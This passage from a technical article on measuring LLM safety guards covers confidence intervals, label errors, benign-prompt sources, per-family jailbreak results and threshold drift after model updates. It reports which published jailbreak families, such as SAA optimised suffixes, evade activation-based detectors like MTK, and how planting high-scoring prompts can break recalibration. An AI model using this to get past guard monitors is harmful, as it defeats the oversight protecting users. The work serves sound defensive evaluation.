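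*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports simulations in which bootstrap intervals of this kind sometimes contained the true value much less often than the intended 95% of the time. For a TPR at a threshold fixed in advance, the Wilson interval is a better choice. It pulls the estimate towards one half, as if the sample had contained about two more successes and two more failures. With 30 attacks and a TPR of 0.88, the textbook formula gives an interval of 0.76 to 1.00, and the Wilson formula gives 0.72 to 0.96. The Wilson formula doesn't apply directly to a partial area, because a partial area isn't a simple proportion.

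### Comparing two guards

When researchers test two guards on the same examples, they should report a confidence interval for the difference in scores. They can compute it with a paired bootstrap, in which they resample the examples many times, score both guards on each resample, and subtract one score from the other. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), a study of face and other biometric matching systems, uses this method at strict thresholds.

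Pairing helps because a hard test set lowers both scores. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

Suppose two guards are tested on the same examples, each guard's partial AUROC has a standard error of 0.05, and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between them then has a standard error of 0.032, compared with 0.071 if the guards were tested on unrelated test sets. A difference of 0.08 would be strong evidence that one guard is better with this pairing, but very little evidence without it. The guards' separate 95% intervals would overlap in either case. Pairing may help less with partial AUROC than with full AUROC because the guards may give their highest scores to different benign examples.

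Before collecting any data, researchers can also simulate the comparison to find out how large a test set it needs. *Ready to ROC?*, a tutorial on such simulations, gives a computing time of one to two hours per analysis for partial areas.

### Examples that belong together

All of these calculations assume independent examples. Ten messages from one conversation are not independent, and neither are ten rewordings of one request. If false alarms within a conversation have a correlation of ρ, then n messages from conversations of m messages each are worth roughly

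n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, 1,000 benign messages from 100 conversations are worth about 270, which is fewer than the 299 needed for a 1% limit.

The usual remedy is to resample whole conversations instead of single messages, as Gao did with agent tasks. *Readout and Operating-Point Sensitivity in Event-Stream Candidate Selection* (2026) resamples whole participants for its max-normalised partial areas, and widens the intervals to allow for its 12 comparisons. Anglin also tested a version that first draws people and then texts from each person. It was more accurate than drawing only people when each person had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when each had written only a few.

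### Attacks mislabelled as benign

Suppose that five of 1,000 examples labelled benign are really attacks. A guard that perfectly separates attacks from benign examples scores these five like other attacks, higher than the 995 that really are benign. With α = 0.01, partial AUROC uses only the ten highest-scoring examples labelled benign, and five of those ten are the mislabelled attacks.

Every attack outscores the five real benign examples, so each of them contributes 1. A mislabelled attack is no different from the other attacks, so a random attack has an even chance of outscoring it, and it contributes 0.5 on average. The expected average TPR is

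(5 · 0.5 + 5 · 1) / 10 = 0.75

The full AUROC averages over all 1,000 examples:

(5 · 0.5 + 995 · 1) / 1,000 = 0.9975

The same errors make up half of the examples that partial AUROC uses but only 0.5% of those that AUROC uses.

With more than ten mislabelled attacks, the top ten contains only mislabelled attacks. The result then depends on the chance that a random attack outscores the j-th highest of the k mislabelled ones. The random attack is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the combined ranking, and j of these places are high enough, so the chance is j / (k + 1). The table gives the expected results for a guard whose only apparent errors come from the mislabelling.

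| Mislabelled attacks per 1,000 benign examples | AUROC | Average TPR up to 1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9995 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9975 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.990 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.975 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

TPR at a 1% FPR stays at 1 until there are more than ten errors, because that limit allows ten false alarms. Partial AUROC starts to fall at the first error because it also includes stricter thresholds.

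Mislabeling harmless examples as attacks distorts the result much less. If five of 1,000 examples labeled as attacks are really harmless and the guard gives them low scores, the average TPR falls only to 0.995.

Both kinds of error occur in public safety benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 cases in which its guard disagreed with a benchmark's label, and judged the label wrong in 731 of them (51.5%). Among the harmful prompts that the guard had apparently missed, it judged 77% to be harmless prompts with the wrong label, which is the less damaging kind of error. *GLiGuard* (2026) found the other kind. Many of its guard's apparent false alarms were prompts that the benchmark had labeled safe on doubtful grounds, so the paper argues that the guard's true FPR is lower than the measured rate.

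In both cases, the developers reviewed their own guard's mistakes, so they had a reason to blame the labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) instead uses several language models and human reviewers to relabel 32,460 examples from nine datasets, including ToxicChat.

For partial AUROC, a much smaller review is enough. In the example with 1,000 benign prompts, someone could read the ten with the highest scores in a few minutes, replacing any mislabelled attacks with the next highest-scoring prompts until all ten are benign. When comparing guards, reviewers should read the top prompts from every guard without knowing which guard flagged them. Correcting labels only where one guard disagrees with them would favour that guard.

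### Where the benign prompts come from

Correct labels don't make benign prompts representative. Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much their source matters for four detectors that read a model's internal activity:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 known benign and 800 known malicious prompts.
- GradSafe uses gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model's weights, and compares them with the gradients of known safe and unsafe prompts.
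- HiddenDetect looks for activity related to refusal.
- A linear probe learns to separate the same 1,600 prompts that MTK uses.

As a baseline, they added windowed perplexity, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. They ran all five on the chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The benign prompts came mainly from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and from real user prompts in ToxicChat and WildChat. Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 Dolly prompts, then applied it to 500 benign ToxicChat prompts. The table gives the share flagged.

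| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance alone could produce false positive rates (FPRs) up to about 9%, but most of the observed rates are higher. Results on WildChat were similar, with 19 of the 20 combinations above 5%. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally few ToxicChat prompts, its FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the small size of the Dolly set doesn't explain the gap.

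One likely reason is that MTK and the linear probe had Dolly prompts among their known benign examples, so they scored new Dolly prompts as especially harmless. A test set from the same source as a guard's training data can inflate the guard's measured performance in the same way.

The choice of source changes the ROC curve itself, and therefore partial AUROC. At the Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2, apparently at an FPR of about 5%. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, it caught 57.0% at an actual FPR of 5.4%. Its average TPR over FPRs up to 5%, measured against ToxicChat, is therefore at most 0.57.

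Benign prompts that resemble attacks can change the result even more. One detector in *PIDS-Bench* flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 1.6%. At the same threshold, it flagged 38% of hard benign prompts. The interval applies only to prompts like the ordinary ones.

If a share h of the benign set is hard, the overall FPR at that threshold is

(1 − h) · 1.2% + h · 38%

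If hard prompts make up 1% of the benign prompts, the overall false positive rate is 1.6%. If they make up 10%, it is 4.9%, and more than three quarters of the false alarms come from them. A partial AUROC on such a mixture would mostly measure how well the detector handles hard prompts, and their weight would depend on how many the test set's creator chose to include. Separate results for a sample of real traffic and for the hard set are more informative.

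### Attack families that a pooled score hides

The attacks raise a similar problem. Tehabsim and colleagues used 12 families of published jailbreaks. SAA and nanoGCG add an optimised suffix to the harmful request. Another family translates the request into Zulu, DrAttack breaks it into innocent-looking parts, and AutoDAN evolves a jailbreak template. PAIR and TAP use another language model to refine the prompt, and three versions of PAP try to persuade the target model to comply. The last two families are a collection of jailbreaks found online and the prompts from the JailJudge benchmark.

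MTK's results varied enormously between families. The table gives its TPR with thresholds set to flag 5% of real users' prompts.

| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

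The AUROC was at least 0.85 for all 16 combinations of family and model in the table. For SAA on Llama 3 it was 0.918, but MTK caught only one of the 500 attacks at an actual FPR of 3.2%. With that AUROC and FPR, the Gaussian model would predict that MTK catches more than half of them.

This can happen when the attacks in a family all get nearly the same score. If a detector catches none of the attacks below an FPR of 8.2% and all of them above it, its AUROC is 0.918. The SAA prompts were very similar, since all 500 contained the same request and differed mainly in the suffix.

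Tehabsim and colleagues used the SAA method to add a suffix to 850 different harmful requests. On Llama 3, the MTK detector caught 0.7% of them with the suffix and 96.9% without it, so the suffix was hiding requests that the detector could otherwise recognise.

A pooled score conceals such a failure because it is a weighted average. If family f makes up a share w_f of the attacks, the pooled TPR at every threshold is the sum of w_f · TPR_f over all families. Integrating both sides up to α gives the same relation for the average TPRs:

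t = Σ w_f · t_f

An attack family that makes up 2% of the test set can lower the pooled partial AUROC by at most 0.02, even if the guard misses every prompt in it. Whoever builds the test set decides each family's share. With every prompt counted equally, MTK's pooled TPR on Llama 3 is 0.75, but it would have been 0.85 if the test had included 50 SAA prompts instead of 500. Real attackers don't keep to these proportions, and once they find a family that works, they can use it exclusively.

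Among detectors that read internal activity, the linear probe on Llama 3 had the highest average detection rate over the 12 families at a nominal 1% FPR, 41.6%, but it caught no SAA attacks. Windowed perplexity had a much lower average AUROC, between 0.52 and 0.60, but it caught every SAA attack on three of the four models because the suffixes are such improbable text. A ranking by pooled score would put it near the bottom despite its value as a second check.

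MTK's results also depended on which known prompts it used for comparison. When the researchers replaced 200 of its malicious prompts with SAA-like ones, its TPR for SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average TPR for the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change cut the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Resampling the test data doesn't capture this variation, so the researchers recommend repeating the evaluation with several sets of known prompts.

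Reporting each family separately makes the estimates less precise. One PAP version had only 19 prompts, so a single prompt changed its TPR by about five percentage points. The tests also used only published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so the detectors could do worse against a determined attacker.

### Model updates under a fixed threshold

Even with a representative test set, the results apply only to the guard as it was when tested. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim measured how much a model update can change the error rates of a fixed probe.

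The study covered 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained each probe on the old version of a model, using 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts, and set its threshold to flag 1% of other benign prompts. They then applied the same probe to the new version's activations. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each and the rest on one, for 18 tests in total. In each test, they redivided the benign prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of any single split.

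In the first nine tests, the update usually turned a base model into one that follows instructions. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine tests covered later updates to instruction-following models and further training steps. Among these, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not have caused the difference.

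| | Mistral 7B, base to instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR at the old threshold | rose from 1.01% to 15.12% | fell by about 95% |
| TPR at the old threshold | rose from 0.396 to 0.791 | fell from 0.738 to 0.365 |
| AUROC | fell from 0.917 to 0.911 | fell from 0.978 to 0.973 |

After the first update, the guard would have blocked about one harmless prompt in seven. After the second, it missed nearly two thirds of the harmful ones. AUROC hardly changed in either case, and it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests.

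A shift in the scores can cause this. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations increases the FPR from 1% to about 15% at a fixed threshold. Attack scores rise by the same amount, so the ranking and any metric calculated from it stay the same. In the real updates, the spread of the scores also changed, and Shire and Kim needed both the shift and the change in spread to account for most of the results.

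Partial AUROC can't detect this drift because each new calculation selects the highest-scoring share α of benign examples under the updated model, which amounts to choosing new thresholds. For the first update in the table, resetting the threshold to a 1% FPR gave a TPR of 0.351, compared with 0.396 before the update. A ranking-based measure would have shown this modest decline, while the guard in use was flagging 15% of harmless prompts.

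To find the drift, an operator has to keep the old threshold and count how many benign prompts the guard flags. Shire and Kim recommend running stored benign prompts through the updated model, which requires no new labels. In the first group of tests, they compared this check with an AUROC-based check across many layers of the models. Counting found 94% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, while the AUROC check found 2%. Counting also raised an alarm in about 11% of the cases without such a change.

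Resetting the threshold on the same stored prompts brought the FPR back to within 2% of its target in all nine tests. Resetting may not restore the old TPR, and it works only if the stored prompts still resemble the traffic.

Mislabelled attacks can also distort the reset, as they do a partial AUROC. A 1% limit on 1,000 stored prompts allows ten flags. When the researchers added ten harmful prompts with very high scores, these used all ten flags and pushed the threshold above every benign prompt's score. The guard then caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts. An operator who stores prompts for this purpose needs to check their labels and prevent attackers from adding to them.
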